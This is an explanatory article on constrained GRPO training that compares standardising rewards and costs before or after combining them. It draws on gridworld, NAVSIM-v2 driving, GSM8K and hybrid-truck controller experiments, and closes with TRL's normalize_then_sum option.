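Counting violations also does not show how serious they are, and low rates take many samples to measure. The gridworld runs below used 64 episodes per update. If each episode counts as either safe or unsafe, one unsafe episode gives a rate of 1.6%, so the rate measured in a single update is either zero or above a limit of 1%.

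### Gridworld, driving and school mathematics

In the gridworld, an agent has to reach a goal without stepping on lava or letting its battery run low. Girgis and colleagues set both limits at 0.01 and trained for 512,000 episodes with five random seeds. When they standardised before combining, violations rose towards their limits as the agent used its allowance, and results were more consistent across seeds. When they combined first, violations dropped to nearly zero early in training and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small.

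A sweep over fixed weights gave a similar result. When reward and cost were combined before being standardised, a lava weight of 0.01 removed almost all visits to lava. Visits fell gradually as the weight rose when the two were standardised first. The cancellation of λ explains this well, because the agent earns reward only for reaching the goal, so a new agent produces many groups in which every episode earns nothing and only the cost varies.

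The driving experiment used NAVSIM-v2, a benchmark built from recorded traffic scenes. A 3-billion-parameter vision-language model plans the car's path for the next four seconds. The overall score ranges from 0 to 1, and is 0 for any scene in which the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, drives in the wrong direction or disobeys a traffic light. The constrained methods had to keep each of the first three violations below 1%. Stage 1 uses real scenes, and stage 2 uses synthetic scenes in which the car starts slightly out of place.

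| Training method | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only, before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Fixed weights, combining first | 0.463 | 0.350 |
| Fixed weights, standardising first | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| Learned multipliers, combining first | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Learned multipliers, standardising first | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.737 | 0.536 |

Standardising first did better in every comparison, but learning the multipliers made a larger difference. Girgis and colleagues chose the fixed weights by hand after looking at the imitation model's weaknesses, yet both fixed-weight models drove worse than the model they started from.

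PPO-Lagrangian had the highest score in stage 2. It caused fewer collisions than the version of Constrained GRPO that standardises first, but made less progress along the route. The published scores have no error bars, so a difference of 0.02 is weak evidence that one method is better.

The training curves show why the order mattered. When the reward and costs were combined before standardising, the multiplier for leaving the drivable area rose almost to its maximum of 1 and the reward's weight fell almost to zero. The car still broke the limit, and its progress, which is part of the reward, kept improving. The formula predicts this for scenes in which all 16 sampled paths obey the rules, because standardising cancels the reward's small weight. When standardising came first, compliance improved within about 1,000 steps and progress fell, as the multipliers were meant to ensure, but only 92.8%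 of the stage 1 test paths stayed in the drivable area, short of the 99% target.

The third test used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The reward favoured short answers, and the limits covered wrong answers, bad formatting and answers that weren't whole numbers. Each cell gives the share of correct answers and the average length in tokens:

| Model size | PPO-Lagrangian | GDPO | Constrained GRPO, combining first | Constrained GRPO, standardising first |
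|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 60.4%, 347 | 62.9%, 297 | 64.0%, 247 | 71.2%, 293 |
| 3 billion | 64.2%, 753 | 77.0%, 330 | 75.1%, 335 | 80.2%, 350 |
| 7 billion | 89.1%, 328 | 76.8%, 127 | 73.1%, 120 | 88.7%, 257 |

With PPO-Lagrangian, the largest model answered slightly more questions correctly, but its answers were longer and the method needed a critic. GDPO also standardises first, but it sets no limit on wrong answers, and with it the largest model gave shorter answers but fewer correct ones.

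Constrained GRPO made a similar trade when it combined the reward and costs before normalising them. When every sampled answer to a problem is right, only length varies, so normalising gives length its full effect on training whatever weight brevity has. Such problems are probably common for the largest model, which may be why the order mattered most there. But Girgis and colleagues report that the limits held on the training problems, so poor transfer to new problems may also have contributed.

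Some settings still had to be tuned for each model size or task. The required share of correct answers was 75%, 90% or 95%, depending on model size, because a limit that a model can't meet may stall training. When the weights have to add up to 1, an impossible limit can take nearly all the weight and leave the other limits unenforced. The multiplier's step size was 0.01 in the gridworld and 0.0001 on GSM8K, even though both tasks measured costs as rates.

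### When the designer's weights matter

Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control*, recommend combining costs before normalising them. They used six costs, including fuel, battery wear and exhaust emissions, to train a controller for a hybrid truck. The controller receives a weight for each cost as an input, so an operator can change the trade-off after training. The battery also has to finish each trip within 0.2 percentage points of 55% charge.

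They prove that, within a group, combining the costs before standardising gives each output an advantage proportional to the difference between its weighted total and the group's average. The six costs therefore keep the operator's weights, and the penalty for missing the battery target keeps its size relative to them. Standardising each cost first replaces its weight w with w/s, where s is the cost's spread in the group, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

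For example, suppose an operator gives fuel and battery wear equal weight, and their spreads are 2 and 0.5. The controller then learns as if the weights were 0.2 and 0.8. If the spreads later become equal, the effective weights return to 0.5 each, although the operator has changed nothing. The controller learns with the operator's chosen weights only if the spreads are equal or a single cost has all the weight.

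The experimental evidence is weaker than the proof. When Rownak and colleagues standardised first, the battery finished up to 0.3 percentage points above its permitted range, and the results varied little with the operator's weights, but that test was a single training run. In their wider comparison, the method kept more trips within the battery range than PPO-Lagrangian, but this doesn't isolate the effect of standardising first.

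The proof is consistent with Girgis and colleagues' result, because both follow from the same formula. Girgis and colleagues want each multiplier to have a predictable effect on its own term, while Rownak and colleagues want the ratios between the terms to match the operator's choice, and no single order can achieve both when the terms' spreads differ.

Standardising first suits problems where the designer has set a limit on cost and the scores have arbitrary scales. The value of λ doesn't matter as long as the cost meets the limit. If a change in spread doubles the effective weight on cost, the cost falls below its limit and λ comes down. Fixed weights don't adjust in this way, so combining first is better when the designer chose the weights deliberately and the costs already share a meaningful scale. Rownak and colleagues created such a scale before training by dividing each cost by a fixed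 reference value for the truck, which removes the units without making the weights depend on the policy.

MO-GRPO and GDPO lie between these cases: their weights are fixed, but their rewards often have no common scale. Standardising each reward before combining them is a sensible default here because it stops one from dominating merely because of its arbitrary range. But equal weights then give each reward equal influence on the update, even if the designer considers some more important than others.

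Combining rewards and costs before normalising them preserves their weights within each group but not across prompts, because each group has a different deviation. Dividing every group by one deviation for the whole batch would preserve the weights across prompts too. Small deviations also need a safeguard. An earlier paper, *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026), sets a minimum for the divisor, mostly in proportion to the average size of the returns. This minimum grows with the reward units, as it should, but adding a constant to every return can also change it.

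A single line of configuration can determine whether a program normalises rewards before or after summing them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an option called `normalize_then_sum` in TRL, a library for training language models. In the guide's example, a correct answer earns 1 and good formatting earns 0.1, with weights of 1 and 0.5. If TRL sums the rewards first, formatting is worth a twentieth as much as correctness. With `normalize_then_sum`, the 0.1 has no effect, so a team that had used small scores to mark minor aims would lose those priorities by switching to this option.
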